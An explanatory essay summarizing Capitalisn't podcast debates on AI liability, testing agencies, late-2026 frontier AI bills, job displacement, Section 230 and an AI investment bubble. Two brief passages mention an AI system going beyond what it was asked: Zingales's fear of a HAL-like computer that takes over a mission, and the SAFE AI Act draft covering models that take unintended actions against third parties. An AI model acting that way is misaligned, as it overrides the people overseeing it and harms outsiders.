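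Zingales was warier of exemptions from liability. He said Section 230, which Congress gave internet platforms in 1996, was "still haunting us", and he predicted that technology billionaires would push for a similar exemption for AI. He imagined the head of a trucking company deciding whether to replace the drivers with self-driving trucks. He said the company would probably hesitate if it were liable, even if the trucks were likely to be safer, but would adopt them as fast as it could if it were exempt.

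The figures in this example are illustrative, since Zingales gave none. Suppose that replacing a driver saves $50,000 a year after the cost of the equipment, and that a serious crash causes $2 million in damages. A truck with a human driver has a 1 percent chance of such a crash each year, so the company already expects to pay $20,000 a year per truck. The company does not know whether the self-driving truck is safer or much more dangerous.

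| Self-driving truck's yearly chance of a serious crash | Expected damages | Company's gain from switching if liable | Company's gain from switching if exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | –$30,000 | $70,000 |

The exempt company gains $70,000 either way, so it has no financial reason to find out which truck it is buying. The liable company should switch only if the chance of a crash is below 3.5 percent. But if it thinks the two rates in the table are equally likely, it still expects to gain $15,000 per truck, so only a cautious company would wait. Zingales's example therefore depends on fear of the unknown as well as on expected damages. If the trucks turn out to be safer, waiting also allows crashes that they would have prevented. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI*, Narayanan said self-driving cars could eventually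 save about a million lives a year, and cited them as a case for moving faster.

User liability is harder to apply when the user is also the victim, as when a person asks a general chatbot about chest pain and gets a dangerous answer. Mullainathan put responsibility on the party "under whose banner" the advice is given. For a general chatbot, that is the company that runs it, so in such cases his rule would hold the developer responsible, not the user.

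### Testing agencies, alignment and McLean's objections

A victim also has to prove that the AI system was at fault, and Zingales did not want courts to rely on companies' claims about their own products. He proposed public agencies that would test AI the way cars are independently crash-tested, a practice he credited partly to the campaigner Ralph Nader. Those tests showed, for example, that bigger cars are not always safer.

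McLean liked the idea of liability in theory, but asked whom anyone would sue if a foreign government used AI to infiltrate the United States, or if AI wiped out jobs across whole communities. She thought the most likely and most frightening harms had no obvious defendant. Zingales disagreed. If Facebook uses AI in a way that lets a foreign government interfere, he said, "You go after Facebook". A doctor who lets a machine read X-rays is likewise liable for the cases it misses. McLean accepted the Facebook example but called it a sliver of the possible damage. She was right about jobs, because workers ordinarily have no claim against an employer merely for replacing them with a machine. Zingales did not propose one, and said only that liability might slow the losses a little.

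McLean also thought AI had far too many uses for the crash-test model. She said the government might need "10,000 different bureaus" to judge whether a system had harmed somebody, and lawyers would then fight over the findings until the cases overwhelmed the courts. Zingales replied that many of the agencies already exist, since regulators check medical devices, cars and other products before or after they reach the market, but that they need more technical skill. McLean asked how they could gain it while Elon Musk was gutting federal agencies. Zingales said Musk was gutting them to prevent that. He had no answer to her concern about the courts, and he shared her fear that lobbyists had captured too much of the government for it to regulate well.

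Narayanan told the hosts in October 2025 that American doctors had adopted AI cautiously, because regulators must approve medical devices and patients can sue. A survey that led to headlines about widespread use found that most doctors were using it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Zingales thought it was wishful thinking to expect those protections to last, since part of Silicon Valley wants to abolish them. Narayanan said he also opposed abolishing them, but would call it a failure of democracy more than a problem with AI.

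Zingales doubted that the government could find independent experts. He argued that people rarely spend years mastering a field in order to stop it, so AI specialists will be too optimistic even if nobody pays them to be. This self-selection surely exists, but it does not always produce optimists. People also enter a field because they think it is dangerous, and McLean had just mentioned the safety disputes between Anthropic and OpenAI and the resignations from OpenAI. Narayanan, an AI specialist, thinks the industry oversells its products.

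On alignment, Zingales took seriously the risk of a system like HAL, the computer that takes over the mission in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said he was "a little bit at a loss" about what to do. In 2023 he had told Mullainathan that liability rules could deal with harm but not steer the technology, which needed some form of governance he could not specify. McLean asked how anyone could regulate safety when the experts disagree about what it is. Liability also works poorly for the worst cases, because a company can lose no more than it owns.

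### The bills of late 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. This is close to Zingales's proposal for testing, but he wanted existing agencies to test AI products in their own fields, whereas the new regulator would test the models themselves. A single regulator partly meets McLean's objection about the 10,000 bureaus, since one office can test a model before thousands of businesses adopt it. But a general test of a model cannot show whether a particular hospital is using it safely.

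Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the medical device approval that Zingales cited. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Zingales wanted to assign liability to "the people using AI, not to the people generating AI". His rule suits a hospital or trucking company, which decides where to use a model and can keep a person in charge. The draft's rule is better when a model does something nobody asked for, because only the developer can retrain the model and many users could not pay for the damage. The draft therefore uses liability to address alignment, a problem for which Zingales had no proposal.

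The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would not have to rely on the companies' own claims. However, the evaluators would work among the specialists whose optimism worried him. The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could help slow displacement, as he wants, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals is law, and McLean's question about whether the United States can adapt in time is still open.

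The campaign pledges the hosts presented in their October 2026 episode on the midterm elections included a pause on AI data centers and a demand that data centers pay for the power grid. According to Chicago Booth Review's summary, nearly every flagship promise ignored the supply shortages behind the high cost of living. Zingales said the party platforms had left him "a little bit depressed" and that neither party had a coherent program. Charging data centers for the grid follows the principle behind his liability rule, since the company that causes a cost would pay it, but neither pledge deals with harm from the models themselves.

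### What platforms promote

Zingales's comments on misinformation have mostly concerned the companies that spread it. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for most of what its users post. He told Narayanan that he had argued for years that this protection should not cover what an algorithm does with those posts. He thinks a company that promotes some posts over others is acting as an editor and should be held responsible for its choices. Limiting the protection in this way would also make it easier to take action against Facebook in his example of foreign interference, if its algorithm had promoted the material.

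Zingales had assumed that the change would require a new law. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that the existing law, if courts interpret it properly, already allows the change. When Zingales asked him to explain, Narayanan declined to discuss it on the record because he had become an expert witness in a lawsuit against most of the leading social media companies.

In May 2026, Wales warned the hosts that weakening Section 230 could make the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, responsible for the site's content. He said its staff would then have to take over from the volunteers who write and police the site, which would destroy the system that makes Wikipedia work. He asks legislators to consider Wikipedia before they regulate social media. Zingales's version of the reform would probably do Wikipedia little harm, since the site does not choose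 articles for each reader to keep them scrolling, but Zingales did not raise the idea with Wales.

### Academics, journalists and falsehoods from AI

Both hosts doubt that there are enough independent researchers and reporters to judge what the platforms do. Zingales said that technology companies own much of the most valuable data and choose which researchers may use it. Narayanan agreed that this makes academics "subservient". He said that medical conferences question him closely about his commercial ties, while computer scientists assume that every professor has some. Zingales thought journalists were dependent too, which is dangerous in a boom because bad news helps to keep markets rational. In the 2021 Capitalisn't episode *The Power of Access in Journalism and Academia*, the hosts had already discussed with the columnist Kara Swisher how companies ration access.

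His sharpest example came from his own profession, economics. He told Yglesias that the Supreme Court, in a case about American Express, had cited a theory of platforms that the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole developed with a grant from Visa. Zingales compared such economists to his father, who could always find a rational justification for whatever his mother had decided, but he did not accuse them of dishonesty. Yglesias agreed that the grant hurt the theory's credibility, but said the question was still hard and needed people who could do the mathematics.

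The hosts have said much less about falsehoods that AI systems produce themselves. Their fullest discussion, in the Wales episode, was more about mistakes than deliberate deception. McLean, who began her career as a fact-checker, said she often found AI to be wrong. She worried that people would one day support a false claim by citing 100 articles, all written by AI. Zingales pointed out that developers increasingly train models on text from other models, which could spread the mistakes further if reputable sources accept them.

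Wales thought Wikipedia was fairly well protected because its editors argue constantly about the quality of sources, but he feared that journalists would be fooled and that Wikipedia would then trust the journalists. He had recently traced a story about a *Titanic* survivor who became an extra in a film about the sinking. Hundreds of websites repeated it, but the only source he could find was a novel. AI was not involved in that case, but it can produce such stories faster. Wales said it lacks a good way to correct them, or to check a recipe it can't taste, outside fields like programming, where a computer can run the code to see if it works.

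Neither host proposed a law against any of this. Zingales suggested teaching more people to check facts, and McLean said that with enough time and money she would create fact-checking courses for high schools. Mullainathan's liability rule would cover part of the problem, since it would make a newspaper as responsible for printing a chatbot's fabrication as for printing a reporter's.

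## Jobs, the pace of change and the AI bubble

Zingales hoped that liability rules would slow the loss of jobs to AI a little, but he never wanted to stop the technology. In the February 2025 discussion, which Chicago Booth Review transcribes, he said he was "very optimistic long term" and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which he regards in retrospect as a great thing. He worried about the pace of change. He had learned that some people call AI's progress a "double exponential", which would make it much faster than that of any earlier technology. He thought that just letting AI "rip" was dangerous because many people would lose out along the way.

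### The Luddites and the case for going slower

His example was the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s because it threatened their livelihoods. In his account, England mechanized as fast as possible and used guns on those who resisted. This brought in the new machines a few years sooner, but he doubted it was worth it. France was not far behind, and he thought it managed the change a little better, without massacring the people who lost out. He would not have blocked industrialization, but he said slowing it down might "not be such a terrible thing".

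The contrast is probably less sharp than Zingales made it. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. But French troops also fought silk workers in Lyon in 1831 and 1834, and hundreds of people died, although the workers had revolted mainly over pay. Zingales also didn't say what France did to slow mechanization, so his example gives governments little guidance on policy.

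His argument doesn't depend on France. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI takes over the jobs of 10 percent of workers, and that up to 1.5 percent of the workforce can find new jobs each year. If the change takes five years, 2 percent lose their jobs each year, and 2.5 percent of the workforce is still unemployed at the end. If it takes ten years, 1 percent lose their jobs each year and all of them find new ones. But the slower change also means going without whatever AI would have produced in the meantime.

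McLean also wanted to give people time to adapt. She blamed part of the country's political upheaval on its failure to manage globalization, and said that whole communities, including children, tend not to recover from such losses. But she wondered whether AI was less useful than people thought, since companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and no gain had appeared in the productivity statistics. She also thought a government that wanted to limit the harm from AI might not know whom to protect, because nobody could tell whom electricity and computers would hurt when they were new.

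Zingales had an answer to the first doubt but not the second. He cited the economist Robert Solow's remark from the late 1980s that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity then rose in the 1990s, once organizations had adapted.

Frey, the Oxford economist who came on the podcast in March 2026, was less impressed by the 1990s. According to the Chicago Booth Review transcript, he said the personal computer and the web were astoundingly powerful but produced only about a decade of faster productivity growth, mostly in the United States. He saw a real risk that AI would disappoint too, partly because institutions might not adjust.

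Zingales asked Frey whether he shared the investor Marc Andreessen's view that every day of delay kills people. Frey wasn't sure, and said he wished nobody had developed the cotton gin, which made slavery more profitable. But he warned that an established company is likely to capture any barrier that slows a technology and keep it in place for a long time. Zingales normally makes this kind of argument himself. It is a serious problem for his position, because he wants a temporary brake, and the companies that benefit will lobby to make it permanent.

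After Frey left, Zingales said that productivity in his native Italy had failed to grow for 25 years, so stagnation was clearly possible. He was less convinced by the suggestion in Frey's history that progress needs political freedom. He argued that a Soviet censor could not easily tell a scientific journal from a political pamphlet, but AI can, so China may be able to block dissent and let the science through. McLean concluded that the book might be a wonderful history but a poor guide to the future, and Zingales agreed.

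### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan expects the economy to change slowly whatever governments do. McLean had "searched hard for an AI skeptic" before inviting him to record the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone’s Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan* in the autumn of 2025. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning normal in the way electricity was. Zingales pointed out that electricity was a huge deal. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy too, but over decades rather than years.

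Narayanan distinguishes development, or building more capable models, from deployment, or using them in hospitals, courts and offices. He thinks the speed of development matters much less than the speed of deployment, because a model brings benefits or risks only when people use it. He therefore called a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence misguided, since no single invention would deliver the benefits all at once.

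McLean asked Narayanan to explain this through law, where AI seemed able to do much of the work of junior staff. He described DoNotPay, a company that began by helping people dispute parking tickets and then claimed to have built a robot lawyer. It offered a million dollars to any lawyer who would argue before the Supreme Court by repeating the robot's words, heard through AirPods. The court doesn't allow electronic devices, the robot lawyer did not exist, and the company got into trouble with the Federal Trade Commission. He thought people believed the claim because companies and reporters treat a good score on the bar exam as proof that a model can practice law, even though lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Testers rely on the exam because it is easy to grade, whereas judging a brief requires an expert, which is expensive.

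He also thought that better AI might not reduce the number of lawyers. He said a *New York Times* article had predicted more than 15 years earlier that software would do so, but the number had gone up a lot. If legal work gets cheaper, people file more lawsuits. Whether the number of lawyers falls depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs for each case, clients must bring twice as many cases to keep every lawyer employed. If they bring only 50 percent more, the profession needs a quarter fewer lawyers.

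Even very elastic demand would not help workers if AI could handle the extra cases alone. Narayanan expects full automation to be rare because a person working with AI should usually do better than AI by itself. That may be true of quality, but an employer may accept slightly worse work to save a salary. A year earlier, in Capitalisn't's *Mailbag* (2024), Zingales said that new jobs have always replaced old ones so far, "a regularity that holds until it doesn't", but that no economic theorem guarantees it.

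### The hosts' doubts and GPT-5

Zingales told Narayanan that it was wishful thinking to count on regulation that part of Silicon Valley wants to abolish. After Narayanan left, Zingales added that anyone who assumes change will be slow has no reason to decide how fast it should be. He called this an optimistic kind of laissez-faire that relies on a government that works very well. McLean feared that AI was "creeping in through the back door", in ways too inconspicuous for the usual safeguards to stop. She thought the comparison with electricity might give people false comfort.

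Some of Narayanan's own examples support her. Schools had to rethink tests and curricula within a year, or even months, because students had started using chatbots. Human resources departments bought software sold as a way to judge job applicants by their facial expressions and body language in a 30-second video. Narayanan called it "an elaborate random-number generator", but it gave employers a seemingly objective way to cut 1,000 applications to 20. Deployment is slow in medicine, where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit, but it can be very fast where a bad decision does the buyer little harm.

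Zingales still said that Narayanan had changed his mind "a bit". GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than people had expected. He thought large language models might be reaching decreasing returns to scale, so progress would continue but stop accelerating.

McLean said she wanted to believe this because she was "pro-human", and then gave evidence against it. OpenAI had just published GDPval, a test in which experts grade AI on real tasks from 44 occupations. Citing an article by her former *Fortune* colleague Jeremy Kahn, she said that within 15 months models had gone from barely credible legal work to work that graders rated as comparable to lawyers' almost half the time. She also gave the other side. GDPval covers only written work, and lawyers negotiate, appear in court, advise clients and make ethical decisions. ("Did you say ethical decision-making?"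 Zingales asked.)

### Faster models, small economic effects

Evidence from 2026 counted against the view that AI capabilities would improve slowly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied how well OpenAI's base models predict OpenAI code they have not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Zingales's guess about decreasing returns was therefore wrong, at least at OpenAI. Frey had said much the same as Zingales in the March episode, when the acceleration had probably already begun.

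In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

Narayanan had also told McLean that current models lacked whatever produces a radical new idea, and that the hard part of science is finding out that something everyone believes is wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler versions within days. Narayanan's other point about science holds up better. He compared AI that produces more papers to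 extra highway lanes in front of a tollbooth, because scientists can absorb only so many new ideas. Mathematicians can absorb a new result quickly when a computer checks the proof, but a new drug still has to go through trials.

The economic evidence favors Narayanan. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (November 2026) called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", 21 months after McLean raised the same doubt. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now allows for an exception, defending the normal-technology view "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though future jobs will be radically different.

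### Messy jobs and workers who assist machines

Garicano came on the podcast in late summer 2026 with a theory about which jobs will last. He, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that it will be the messiest jobs, not the hardest. According to Capitalisn't, the hosts pressed him on where the theory applies and where it fails. In Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he began by distinguishing tasks from jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, draws the same distinction and suggests that AI could take over many tasks without eliminating the jobs they belong to.

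The year's results in mathematics fit the theory, since proving a theorem is extremely hard but tidy, with fixed rules and a clear test of success. Running a school is messy, because the head teacher deals with parents, budgets and a broken boiler on the same morning, and nobody could write down all the rules. The theory is weaker if employers can make the work tidier. Factory owners once divided a craftsman's job into simple steps that a machine could do, and companies may reorganize office work for AI in the same way.

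AI can also make a job worse without eliminating it. On Capitalisn't in December 2025, Doctorow borrowed the word "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine. A "reverse centaur" is a person who has to assist a machine, at the machine's pace. He imagined a therapist monitoring 25 chatbot conversations at once, ready to step in when one goes wrong. In this scenario, the chatbots make mistakes faster than anyone could catch them, and the therapist takes the blame. Narayanan would count this as a person working with AI, so his prediction that full automation will be rare is less reassuring than it sounds.

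Doctorow was wrong about programmers, or at least his claim is out of date. He said AI could write small pieces of code but could not do software engineering, which requires understanding the whole system. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days.

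Acemoglu cares more about the direction of the technology than its speed. He told Capitalisn't in August 2026 that most of the problem would be solved if talented people in technology set out to build "more human complementary AI" instead of simulated intelligence. In an earlier episode, *Is Technological Progress Good for Everyone?*, he had called for incentives to make technology raise workers' productivity as well as automate their jobs. Zingales's argument doesn't address this concern, because AI that companies design to replace workers will still replace them if it arrives slowly. But Acemoglu is asking developers to act against a strong financial interest. Doctorow argued that investors can justify their spending on AI only if it replaces an enormous amount in wages, and a tool that helps a worker do a better job doesn't save the employer that worker's wage.

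### Who has lost work so far

Employment studies from 2026 partly answer McLean's question about whom to protect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of people working in those occupations.

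AI may not be the whole cause. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). But if companies are adjusting by hiring fewer beginners, rules against dismissing workers would protect the wrong people. In the Narayanan interview, McLean asked how the profession would train senior lawyers without junior ones, then apologized for the tangent. It may have been her most useful question about jobs, because a shortage of experienced people would take years to appear.

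### Basic income and the value of work

In the October 2024 mailbag episode, a listener complained that the hosts always turned to the dignity of work when they discussed universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), as if people would quit their jobs once they received it. He said millions of Americans already have investments that could pay them more than any feasible basic income, and most of them still work. McLean laughed because she had been thinking "but the dignity of work" as he spoke, and she said he was right.

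Zingales thought a basic income might still discourage some work, but his main concern was that AI would take away jobs that give people pride and a position in their community as well as an income. He cited the "deaths of despair" in the Midwest, from suicide, drugs and alcohol. They had some form of subsidy and weren't starving, he said of the people there, but losing their jobs had destroyed their lives. So he would not "let AI rip and pay everybody a UBI". The listener's example doesn't answer this, since wealthy people can go on working only while somebody wants their work. But Zingales's argument shows only that a basic income isn't enough, and people who have lost their jobs are still better off with the money.

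McLean doubted the listener's other hope, that a basic income would force employers to offer better jobs. She noted that many supporters of a basic income are technology billionaires and suggested, in what she called a conspiracy theory, that they want a class of people with just enough money to keep consuming content.

### The bubble

By October 2025, the hosts were also worried about what would happen if spending on AI stopped. Zingales said AI investment had added 1.1 percentage points to American economic growth in the first half of the year, more than consumer spending had. Railroads, electricity and the internet had each produced a stock-market bubble, and he thought another was due. McLean quoted Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan, who had calculated that AI-related shares accounted for 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since the release of ChatGPT.

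She expected a crash to be far worse than the dot-com one. Cisco, which sold the equipment for the internet boom, was worth more than $500 billion in March 2000 and then lost over 80 percent of its value, though it survived. The chip designer Nvidia was worth $4.56 trillion, about nine times as much, which is alarming. Nvidia was also worth roughly 15,000 times as much as Pets.com, the most famous failure of that period, but Cisco is a better comparison because Pets.com was tiny even then, worth about $300 million at its peak.

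Furman's estimates suggest that the economy depends less on the construction boom than Zingales's figure implies. Furman calculated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. Zingales's figure measures growth over half a year, while Furman's measure the size of the economy, so they are not directly comparable. But Furman also found that companies spend most of the money on imports. If a company pays $100 for a server and $70 of that buys foreign parts, American output rises by only $30. Losing 0.6 percent of GDP would hurt, but a crisis on the scale of 2008 would require something more, such as a wave of defaults.

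McLean thought AI could bring both a bubble and mass unemployment. Investors might be paying far too much for a technology that will take people's jobs. A crash would then do damage first, followed by job losses from AI. She called this perhaps "the most pessimistic take possible". She has spent her career writing about similar cases, in which investors misprice a real business.

The guests disagreed about how bad a crash would be. Narayanan didn't know whether there was a bubble, but thought AI might fulfill investors' hopes too late for the people who had paid for it, especially since the chips lose value quickly. Doctorow predicted a crash far worse than 2008, and expected it to leave behind cheap chips, unemployed statisticians and useful open models. Mokyr told the hosts in the autumn of 2026 that the investment figures worried him a great deal and that AI was "something of a speculative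 bubble", but that this was not abnormal. According to Chicago Booth Review, he would still go faster, because demography and climate change are urgent problems.

Zingales expected pain, partly because he thought the boom was hiding the damage from Trump's policies. But he also thought a crash might force companies to reorganize in useful ways. Mass production spread through American industry during the Great Depression, he said, and productivity rose enormously while millions were out of work. He compared this to the Second World War, when the Germans defeated Britain and France by using tanks better. The British, and later the Americans, then learned quickly. His argument about a crash fits badly with what he had said about the Luddites. In February he wanted to spread displacement over more years so that workers could find new jobs, but a slump would concentrate it when new jobs are hardest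 to find.

A year later the boom had grown. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) put the year's planned capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to about $740 billion combined, compared with the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware reported for 2025. Revenue had grown too. Doctorow had said the whole industry claimed to make $60 billion a year, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. But the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). If they borrow to cover the difference, a fall in AI's prospects would hurt lenders as well as shareholders.
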